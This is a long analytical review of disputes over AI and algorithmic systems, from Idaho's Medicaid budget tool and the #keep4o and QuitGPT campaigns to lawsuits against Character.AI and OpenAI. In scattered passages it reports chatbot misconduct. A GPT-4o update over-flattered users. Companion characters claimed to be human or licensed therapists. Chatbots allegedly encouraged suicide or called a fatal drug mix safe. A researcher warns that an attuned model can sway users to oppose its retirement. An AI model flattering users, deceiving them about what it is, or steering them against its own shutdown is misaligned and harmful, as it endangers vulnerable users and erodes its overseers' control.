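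Whether the plaintiffs won depends on which outcomes one counts. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* lists the case as "Won". According to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 until a new system is ready, so the delay in replacing the old one has not brought back the original cuts. Pi and colleagues code the outcome as abandonment of the tool, with the dispute still open. "Abandonment" looks wrong, because the court's 2025 order describes the old tool as still in use, with protections against its lower results. The coding also leaves out the restored money, which is the plaintiffs' clearest gain.

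The paper also treats the case as a lesson in changing the argument, because the plaintiffs turned to due process when trade secrecy kept them from examining the formula. The record supports this only loosely, since the state had to disclose the formula early and the 2016 ruling rested partly on defects in the tool. The paper is more convincing about the years after 2017. The plaintiffs had a well-documented harm, a strong organisation behind them and a favourable judgment, but the outcome still depended on whether anyone could make the state carry out its promise.

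In Wiener's terms, the case began as an objection and became norm-building. The plaintiffs' lawyers helped choose the replacement tool. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an official who oversees a settlement for the judge. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), people who use the services drew up a list of what they expected of her, including a statewide listening tour and a working group with disabled members, and she agreed to it. This unusually good access came from a court order, but it did not guarantee a good choice of tool. The judge found no sign that anyone in the earlier working group had foreseen the trouble over the manual.

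The delay also affected providers of home support. Spokane Public Radio's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026) reports that legislators cut payments to them by $21.8 million for the year from July 2026. Some argued that the state had raised those payments in 2022 partly because it expected the new budget tool, which never arrived. An account attached to committee minutes of the Idaho Legislature (2026) traces the failure to deliver the tool to new concerns that the plaintiffs' lawyers raised in spring 2022, whereas Winmill had put more weight on the department's decision to delay.

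### Why some disputes end in days and others stall

Other institutions gave in almost at once. In August 2020, after the pandemic stopped school exams, the British government used an algorithm to set grades for A-levels, the exams that decide university places. It lowered nearly 40% of the grades teachers had assessed, and state schools fared worst. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, defended the system as "robust". Students protested, lawyers threatened to sue, and within days the government went back to the teachers' grades.

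In May 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) replaced its human helpline with a chatbot, Tessa, and users soon found it giving weight-loss tips. When one of them posted her experience on Instagram, a NEDA vice-president accused her of lying, then deleted the comment after other users protested. NEDA suspended Tessa in June.

In both cases the harm was immediate and it was clear whose decision had caused it. Reversing course was also easy, because the teachers' grades already existed and NEDA could switch Tessa off. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that owners give up a stand-alone chatbot more easily than an algorithm that other procedures depend on. But a quick reversal can be partial. In NEDA's case, Pi and colleagues record only the chatbot's shutdown, not a return of the helpline staff. Of the 13 disputes that they code as over within a year, the challengers won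 no substantial change in three.

European regulators have penalised Clearview AI but have largely been unable to make it pay. The American company collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search tool that identifies people from them. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands imposed penalties totalling €95.7 million. Clearview argues that European law does not apply to it because it has no office in the EU and serves no clients there. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview's executives, presumably because authorities can act more easily against managers who travel to Europe than against a company with no assets there.

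Canada got further with Clearview. Its privacy commissioners began investigating in early 2020, and by July the company had suspended its contract with the federal police and left the country, though it did not change its product. The obvious difference is that Clearview had a customer in Canada.

From comparisons like these, Pi and colleagues derive five factors that shape a dispute:

- how tangible the harm is, and how clearly it traces back to someone's decision
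- whether challengers form coalitions and attract attention
- what giving in would cost the institution, and whether it has an alternative
- whether anyone can enforce a ruling
- how the challengers frame the problem

The researchers argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, European regulators had documented Clearview's practices thoroughly but still could not collect their fines. The claim is plausible, but the researchers drew the factors from the same 43 cases they are meant to explain. Some factors are also easier to identify afterwards. In early August 2020, the government's supporters might have called a return to teachers' grades unthinkable, but a week later it was the available alternative. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to score new disputes on all five factors before anyone knows how they end.

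The paper sorts outcomes into four levels: remedies for individuals, changes to the system or its withdrawal, changes to wider policy, and little or no result. The levels need not occur in order, and one need not lead to the next. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, restricted minors' use before any court had decided a family's claim against it. In Idaho, individuals got their money back but the system stayed in place.

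### What the collections leave out

Because all three collections depend mainly on the press, they usually miss complaints that companies settle privately or that complainants drop. Richards and colleagues note that their database also consists almost entirely of reports in English, many submitted by a few contributors.

Running lists of news include some of the missing cases. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) follow opposition to AI as it happens. Pi and colleagues include only one dispute over a data centre, in Peculiar, Missouri. The Network's updates for one winter mention others in Virginia, Oklahoma, Georgia, Pennsylvania, New Jersey, London, Buckinghamshire and Edinburgh. They also cover quieter resistance, such as Amazon employees who avoid the company's own coding tool despite pressure from managers to use it.

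The Network openly takes a side ("Everyone hates data centres") and is quick to call a result a victory, so it is a better guide to the variety of disputes than to their outcomes. Adding up such lists wouldn't give a success rate either, because it isn't clear what counts as one dispute. For example, Clearview accounts for three of Pi and colleagues' 43 cases.

The more serious gap for understanding who changes developers' rules is in the coverage of norm-building. Pi and colleagues excluded manifestos, scholarly critiques and general online discussion because these make no actionable demand of a particular institution. They also excluded consultation and joint design because these are less adversarial than contestation. Their search terms, which include "sue" and "strike", are also unlikely to find someone who drafts a better rule. These choices make sense in a study of confrontation, but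 they mean the collection can't be used to test Wiener's belief that norm-building is rarer than objection.

Pi and colleagues' collection still includes some norm-building. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded San Francisco to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition and to require public approval of new surveillance tools. Pi and colleagues code this campaign as "proactive", meaning that it came before the harm, whereas Wiener uses the word for norm-building. The campaign was proactive in both senses, but a boycott launched before a product's release would be proactive only in the first. In 2024 a lawsuit alleged that police had got round the ban, and voters loosened the rules on surveillance.

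The Network's updates contain more examples. In early 2026, 15,000 nurses in New York went on strike, partly over AI, and won AI safeguards in their contracts for the first time. In Britain, 97% of submissions to a government consultation rejected a plan to make it easier for AI companies to train on copyrighted work, and the government backed away from it. The nurses reached a contract agreement by striking, which suggests that a study of only confrontation or only cooperation will miss how the two combine.

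### Which findings apply to AI developers

Only seven of the 43 cases target makers of chatbots or large language models over those products. At least 16 target governments, police forces or other public bodies, so the collection provides limited evidence about companies such as OpenAI.

Pi and colleagues advise challengers to frame their case around due process, the plaintiffs' most successful legal argument, citing the Idaho case and the Houston teachers' case. In the United States, that constitutional right binds governments but not private companies, so a ChatGPT user who loses an account or a feature they relied on would need another basis for a claim, such as contract or consumer law.

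The ways companies resist challenges transfer much better to model developers. Any company can plead trade secrecy, and a model developer is especially well placed to deny responsibility, since other businesses build its model into their own products. Richards and colleagues found no response from a large technology company in cases where another business had deployed its language model, but found several responses where the company had deployed the model itself. They also saw tentative signs, based on very few incidents, that a company's response depends on who is harmed. Microsoft answered the scandal over Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages, with a blog post, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when an organisation was harmed.

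Johnson and colleagues found that critics brought down consumer products faster than systems that institutions use on people who may not know about them. This pattern should help chatbot users, who can see what the product does and post the evidence. It is less helpful to someone whose employer or insurer runs a language model behind the scenes, or to the target of a deepfake made with a tool she has never used.

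How much an institution would lose by giving in probably matters as much for developers as for other institutions. Pi and colleagues found that challenges stalled when they threatened an institution's central interests and the harm had not yet happened. Both were true of the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause the training of their most powerful models. A developer can add an age limit or withdraw one feature and keep its business intact, so smaller demands like these should succeed more often. This is still a prediction, because the collection includes so few developers.

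## Studies of users who protest, boycott or leave

The collections of cases contain few disputes with chatbot makers, but since August 2025 users have started three large ones. OpenAI's customers protested against the withdrawal of GPT-4o. A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to abandon ChatGPT over OpenAI's politics and military work. In China, users protested when companies shut down their AI companions as new national rules took effect. Researchers have studied the GPT-4o and Chinese protests through public posts. The evidence on QuitGPT is thinner and consists mostly of the organisers' counts and one firm's estimates of app use.

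### Leaving, complaining and boycotting

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between exit, when an unhappy customer leaves, and voice, when the customer stays and presses for change. A company that loses a customer loses money but learns little about the reason. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, cancelled his $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription in early 2026. He was already tired of its weak coding and meandering replies when he learned that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had made a political donation, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. When a survey asked what would have kept him, he wrote "Don't support the fascist regime." OpenAI learned of his political objection only because of the survey, and his answer didn't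 mention the weak coding.

A complaint gives a reason but requires little of the complainer, so the company has to guess how many complainers will leave. A boycott combines exit and voice, because organisers ask many people to leave at once, explain why and usually name the terms for coming back. A boycott should therefore be the clearest signal, provided the company believes the number of people said to be leaving.

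Giving up a free account sends a more ambiguous signal. A commenter in the forum discussion *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* pointed out that it saves OpenAI the cost of answering that user's prompts, though it may also worry investors.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

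*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag, written by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers coded every post. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model and about 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, with 6% doing both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories.

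Lai also examined which posts used language about rights, consent or having a say. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% did, compared with 15% of other posts. Expressions of grief showed no clear link to mentions of lost choice. Among the 31 posts with the harshest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% used rights language. Lai calls the removal of choice a "key catalyst" of the protest, which goes further than the data. The study matched lists of words within posts written after the event, and accusing a company of forcing a change is already close in meaning to complaining about consent.

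Few of these users talked about moving to a rival. Lai attributes this to their seeing the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model ("Without the 4o, he's not Rui"), so leaving could not bring it back. That probably explains part of the pattern, but people who had already left also had little reason to post under "keep4o".

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model related to the one in dispute, coded the posts. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 48% made a specific demand. The table gives selected demands as a share of those posts. A post could contain more than one demand.

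| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour, for example by rerouting chats | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Provide fair notice, time to migrate and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve old models for the long term | 4% |
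| Compensate users | 1% |

More posts demanded accountability from OpenAI than asked for the model back. Some demands amount to norm-building, because notice periods and permanent copies of old versions would apply to every retirement, not just this one. Some users also wanted OpenAI to publish a retired model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it.

The percentages may be unreliable. Wu had tested the coding of users' reasons on 200 posts but had not yet tested the coding of their demands. The accounts also averaged about ten posts each, so a few persistent people may have written much of the material.

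The dispute was partly about safety. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as reducing unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked, so even customers who had GPT-4o back did not always get it. The protesters won a concession on tone in October, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o (*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, 2026). That same month, the company made its written rule on attachment stricter by adding a section to the Model Spec that discourages emotional reliance.

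On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced the final withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback about the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose a friendlier style or adjust the warmth of the answers. It added that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI had restored the model only to paying customers and did not specify whether the percentage was of those customers alone. The figure also does not measure how badly losing the model would affect the people who still used it.

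OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could still use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and large organisations can still switch on some older models for a limited transition period. Individual subscribers got no extension. In August 2026 programmers could still use a November 2024 version, but OpenAI had not kept a fixed copy of the later version.

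OpenAI promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when". Its notice period for GPT-5.6 Sol in November was twice as long as the one for GPT-4o. Users may have helped make giving notice a habit, though the promise sets no minimum period.

The campaign made much the same demand of OpenAI over both withdrawals, in August 2025 and February 2026, but OpenAI gave way only in August. Wu found that posting peaked around the February retirement, so the volume of protest cannot explain the difference. By February OpenAI had replacements to offer and, by its own count, few remaining users to disappoint, which fits Pi and colleagues' view that an institution's costs and alternatives matter. It also faced lawsuits over harm to chatbot users.

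Posts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because they show what users wrote and when, but not what executives read or how many subscriptions lapsed. OpenAI's account is better evidence for the August reversal. The company attributes it to feedback from some paying users who wanted more time and preferred the model's warmth. OpenAI has reason to present itself as responsive to users, but it also has cancellation records that outsiders lack.

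### QuitGPT

The QuitGPT campaign began in late January 2026 with a few dozen left-leaning activists in their teens and twenties. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, and that US immigration authorities were screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on OpenAI's technology. The campaign grew rapidly at the end of February, when OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon.

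The organisers state their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They want OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the tech industry's political funds. They also want the company to refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. Only the demand about surveillance and weapons concerns a safety norm, so someone who leaves over the donations gives OpenAI no reason to rewrite its usage policy.

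The campaign's total rose quickly, partly because it began to include more kinds of support. In February, Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* described the total as a count of pledges to cancel. By March it also included people who had only shared messages about the boycott, according to Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (2026) and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. The main outside estimate comes from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower, whose analyst Lee measured the reaction to the Pentagon deal in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (2026).

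| Figure | What it measures | Who produced it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | Sign-ups on the campaign's website | QuitGPT | Attack of the Fanboy |
| 700,000 | Pledges to cancel | QuitGPT | Dagens |
| 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared messages or signed up | QuitGPT | Farrant |
| 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared news | QuitGPT | FOX 4 |
| 4.5 million | People who joined through social media and a petition | QuitGPT | *Raving Against the Machine* |
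| 200,000 | Cancellations the campaign believes it caused | QuitGPT | *Raving Against the Machine* |
| 295% | Rise in US uninstalls on 28 February from the day before | Sensor Tower | Lee |

In its introduction to an interview with QuitGPT's organisers, Psst.org credits QuitGPT with getting more than four million people to cancel subscriptions, but the organisers claim about 200,000 in the interview. Psst.org verified neither number. The organisers also claim that the cancellations took $1.5 billion off OpenAI's "market cap", but the company had no publicly traded shares from which to measure such a fall.

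They put the rise in uninstalls at almost 600%, about twice Lee's figure. Lee published percentages without totals, and deleting an app does not cancel a subscription. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13% on the Saturday of the deal and by another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Worldwide, daily users rose by 3% on Monday. Claude benefited most visibly, overtaking ChatGPT in US downloads for the first time on 2 March, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times larger.

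The boycott may have influenced one rule. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*, Altman admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement and planned to amend it to exclude domestic surveillance of US citizens. The planned amendment came close to one of the boycott's demands, but it covered only a single contract. The organisers also mention pressure from employees at the same time. Their list of achievements doesn't include any change to OpenAI's published policies or an end to the donations. The campaign was still running in June, when Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported on it again.

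QuitGPT's organisers cite the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's advice that boycotts work best when they are narrow and easy. QuitGPT was fairly narrow and easy, since a subscriber could switch to Gemini or Claude. In September 2026 the AI critic Gary Marcus called for a much broader boycott. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the leading laboratories were doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent. His objection is more directly about safety than QuitGPT's, but a boycott of the whole industry is harder to join. It also gives a single company less reason to improve its rules, because doing so might not bring its customers back.

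### Chinese users and their lost companions

On 10 April 2026, five Chinese government agencies published the Interim Measures, rules for services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The rules, which took effect on 15 July, forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence that damages users' real relationships and from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors. Although the rules do not impose a blanket ban on such companions for adults, Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qianwen withdrew the feature that let users create their own AI characters. Other services, including ByteDance's Maoxiang, kept theirs and added restrictions.

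Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, examined the reaction on RedNote, a Chinese social network, between 10 April and 10 August. Their searches found 4,035 posts with images, of which a language model judged 1,556 relevant. The researchers sampled 120 of these, but 31 vanished before they collected the discussions. They analysed the remaining 89 posts, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Two coders agreed well on the 30 discussions they both coded, with an average score of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement.

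The study groups the discussions into five themes. Users tried to save their companions by keeping old accounts, moving chat histories elsewhere or rebuilding the characters on other systems. They judged whether the result was still the same companion, and often remained unconvinced even with a complete archive. They argued about whether regulators or companies were to blame, and about who had the right to govern such relationships. They also helped one another while quarrelling over tactics.

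Much of the argument about blame concerned differences between services. One user reasoned that if the new rules had forced Doubao to close its characters, other companion services should have faced restrictions too. The user suspected ByteDance of steering people towards Maoxiang. A commenter answered that Maoxiang had different safeguards and was meant more for role-play. The researchers could not tell who was right, because they had only users' accounts of what the companies did.

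Users also disputed the official idea of unhealthy dependency. Some replied that people turn to an AI because they are lonely, in distress or at odds with their families, and that removing it leaves them with even less support. They argued that protection that simply takes away access can defeat its own purpose. Yuan and colleagues add that none of this shows the relationships are harmless.

Some users stopped at objection. They cancelled subscriptions, posted bad reviews or condemned the restrictions as "one-size-fits-all". Others proposed different rules:

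- stronger protection for minors, with adults free to choose what role a companion plays
- identity checks or reasonable charges, if established relationships could continue
- time reminders and limits on particular functions instead of complete removal
- clear reasons for decisions about accounts, and a way to appeal
- longer notice, full exports, read-only access to old chats and help with moving

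These users were building norms, many of which the regulators shared. The Measures already require reminders after two hours of continuous use, a special mode for minors, a way to copy chat histories and working complaint channels. On these points the users accepted the state's rules and disputed how companies had applied them. Their requests for longer notice and help with moving went further, since the Measures require advance notice of a closure but set no minimum period.

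The researchers did not follow individuals over time, so they cannot show that the same people objected first and proposed rules later. They also have no evidence that any regulator or company acted on the proposals. One user who tried to claim a refund reported that the contact channel no longer existed. People can evidently work on building norms without any access to those who make the rules.

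The quarrels over tactics showed that a boycott might hurt other users. Some Doubao users wanted to flood Maoxiang with bad reviews to put pressure on ByteDance, which owns both. Maoxiang's users objected that this would hurt people who had companions there, and others worried that infighting would weaken everybody's case.

Fourteen of the 34 sampled posts from after the shutdown had disappeared, and either their authors or RedNote could have removed them. If posts criticizing the government were more likely to be removed, the remaining posts would overstate how much users blamed companies.

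### Vocal users and their welfare

The protesters in these studies may not represent users as a whole. Lai studied 381 accounts, while the product has hundreds of millions of weekly users, and people who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag. Posts can also understate distress. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that people who grieve for an AI companion may expect ridicule and keep quiet. Hashtag studies are therefore a good way to identify kinds of grievance, but they don't reliably show how common those grievances are.

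A more serious reply is that attached users may want something that is bad for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets #keep4o as grief over a broken attachment, not a rational judgment that the newer models were less capable. It relays one researcher's warning that an emotionally attuned model can influence people to oppose its retirement. If that is right, the protest is partly a symptom of the harm that OpenAI was trying to reduce. The concern has some basis, since in April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

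However, if every protest by an attached user counts as evidence of unhealthy attachment, no such user could ever have a valid complaint. Some objections were also practical. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, quotes a writer who had valued GPT-4o's sharp critiques of fiction and found that GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story when it had not.

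Withdrawal of a companion can also do harm, and *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments* describes users' grief as comparable to bereavement. These studies of posts cannot show whether people end up better off without a companion, because none of them measured users' wellbeing before the withdrawal and for some time afterwards.

The conflict between what users want and what is good for them mostly concerns whether an AI companion should stay available. It matters less when users ask for an explanation or a copy of their chats, because a company could grant either while still removing a model it considers dangerous. How much advance notice to give is harder to decide, because each extra week gives users time to prepare but also prolongs their use of the model.

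## People harmed, regulators and courts

The users who protested over GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to keep it available. Other people have sued chatbot makers because they believe the product contributed to a relative's death. Unlike an online campaign, a lawsuit legally requires the company to respond.

In an American civil case, the complaint contains only allegations. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss it. In ruling on that request, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. If the judge lets the case proceed, each side must give relevant documents to the other. A trial may establish what happened, but many cases settle first.

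### A mother's case against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app in which users chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Judge Anne Conway set out Garcia's allegations in an *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Some conversations were romantic or sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team, and a therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. He died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

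Garcia objected mainly to missing safeguards. The app did not confirm users' ages, and users could not report problems or filter out indecent content. Until August 2024 it was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds. Many characters insisted they were real people when asked, and some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Nobody in the case defended harming children, so the dispute was over how the fundamental norm against it applies to a company that sells invented companions.

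Google was a defendant because the founders had developed an earlier chatbot, LaMDA, there. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company. Google later supplied that company with computing power, and in August 2024 the two companies announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal. Conway ruled that, if Garcia's account was true, Google's internal research on the dangers could support an inference that Google knew its partner was distributing a defective product. According to Futurism, Google replied that the companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not designed or managed the app.

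This part of the ruling gives developers an incentive not to study dangers, because a company that records what it finds creates evidence that it knew. It is harder to show that a company knew about a danger it never studied, though a court may still find that it should have known.

### Speech or product

Character Technologies argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. Its lawyers cited failed lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. If it had succeeded, the defence would have ended the case whatever the facts were, and probably protected other chatbot makers from similar claims.

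Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But the company had to show that a chatbot's output is speech. It had compared its characters to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway also drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform that leaves content decisions to an AI is still making an expressive choice of its own. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage, but she did not rule that it isn't speech.

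AM 590 The Answer's *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* reports that the company's lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, called the court's analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and pointed out that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The group has a point, because people read a chatbot's words as they read any others, and a rule about what it may tell them affects what they can learn. But Garcia did not need to win the whole argument about speech, because much of her case concerned how the app worked.

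She relied partly on strict product liability, which can make a manufacturer liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took care. The doctrine covers goods such as water heaters and cars, but courts generally refuse to apply it to ideas. The company said its app was a service. A Florida court had already treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when an injured man blamed its distracting design for a crash. Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions within it.

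A missing age check is clearly a matter of product design. A character's remark about suicide looks like expression, though Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Her distinction between design and expression will be harder to apply to a model's general behavior. If training makes a chatbot agree with nearly everything users say, a plaintiff can call that a design choice, and the company can answer that the agreement is only words. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a legal guide, treats the ruling as a sign that courts are extending the design-based approach from social media to AI systems.

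Conway also allowed most of the other claims:

- **Negligence.** By releasing the app, the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.
- **Failure to warn.** Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers.
- **Deceptive practices.** Characters claimed to be human. Garcia had not alleged that Sewell believed the therapist characters were licensed, so this claim rested on their apparent humanity.
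- **Unjust enrichment.** The company had received subscription fees and personal data that it might be unfair to keep.

She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress because Florida law typically requires physical contact and the conduct was in any case directed at the son, not the mother. She made no finding about whether the app caused Sewell's death.

### What Character.AI changed, and when

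Garcia wanted money and more safety measures. Judging by the dates, she got some safety measures before any court had ruled.

| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | The app's rating for ages twelve and over ends | Change before the suit |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Allegation |
| The same day | The company announces suicide-prevention resources | Change |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of the case proceed | Ruling on the law |
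| November 2025 | The company stops under-18s from having open-ended chats | Change |
| January 2026 | The parties agree to settle | No finding |

The same-day announcement shows why the order of events can be weaker evidence of cause than it seems. The company could hardly have prepared the resources in a few hours. It may have known the suit was coming, or it may have been working on the resources since the death.

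The ban on open-ended chats for minors had several possible causes, and the public record cannot show how much each mattered. Other families had sued by then. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had ordered Character Technologies, OpenAI, xAI and four other companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children. That month, Garcia (2025) took her complaint to the US Senate and objected to chatbots whose memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Character Technologies was also still defending a case that Conway had refused to dismiss.

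The settlement removed the best chance of finding out, because a trial might have put the company's internal messages in front of a jury, and an appeal might have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. A settlement can still be better for a grieving family, since it brings compensation without years of further litigation. But other people learn less from it and cannot cite it as proof that the app was defective.

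### Families against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month, long before any court finding.

In an amended complaint that October, the Raines challenged a written rule as well as the product, alleging that OpenAI had weakened its instructions on suicide before Adam died. They claimed that an earlier version required the model to refuse such conversations, while the later one required it to continue them and offer support. The older rule isn't obviously safer, because a chatbot that ends the conversation may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. The family's argument is stronger if the model kept talking to Adam but failed to steer him towards help.

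OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply, blaming misuse and citing its terms, which required minors to have a parent's consent and forbade using ChatGPT for self-harm. Both sides therefore relied on the company's rules, the family as evidence of carelessness and OpenAI as a defence. A rule against self-harm is a weak defence if it does nothing to protect a suicidal teenager.

By October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). State governments then drew on these suits in their own cases. Iowa's petition cites suits by parents who allege that ChatGPT encouraged their child's suicide, and by others who say it told their teenage son that a fatal combination of drugs was safe, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*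 (2026). When several complaints cite the same death, they repeat one allegation rather than confirm it.

### Florida's attempt to reach the training of models

Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, reported that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by 9 April. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, his office then began a criminal investigation after prosecutors read logs of ChatGPT's conversations with the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT was responsible. It described the product as a general-purpose tool that hundreds of millions of people use for legitimate purposes.

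The civil suit followed on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing OpenAI's page on parental controls, then disputes it in the first numbered paragraph with the words "Not so." It names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five OpenAI entities. Much of it relies on the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, which was also the basis for Garcia's deception claim. Florida applies the act in three ways.

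Florida first accuses OpenAI of deception, meaning statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Its examples include the slogan "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and the claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. This theory can make a voluntary promise enforceable in court, but OpenAI could easily avoid such claims by dropping the promise without changing the model. A developer that promises little may therefore be safer from this kind of claim than one that promises a lot and keeps most of its promises.

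Florida also calls OpenAI's terms unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair both in how consumers accept them and in what they contain. Users must accept the terms or not use the service, and Florida argues that children cannot realistically bargain over them. The unfair practices it lists include features that prolong use and a lack of age verification.

The third argument concerns children's data. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires notice and verifiable parental consent before a service knowingly collects personal information from children under 13. Florida expressly brings no federal claim, but it treats a breach of the act as an unfair practice under state law. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. A court may impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a company acts wilfully if it should have known that its conduct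 was unfair. Ten thousand violations would allow a penalty of up to $100 million, but a court would first have to decide what counts as one violation.

Florida's product liability claims go further than Garcia's. The state argues that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT safer by listening to its own scientists and keeping the safety research teams it dissolved. A research team, unlike an age check, is not part of the product, so a court may see these decisions as evidence of negligence rather than a product defect. If the argument succeeded, product liability would extend to the internal decisions behind a safety framework.

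On 28 September 2026 Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) lists the six things he wanted the court to stop OpenAI from doing:

- developing any AI model without independent outside safeguards and approval
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without first giving written notice
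- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and accuracy, or failing to warn about them
- claiming human attributes that ChatGPT does not have
- letting ChatGPT prolong conversations to keep users engaged

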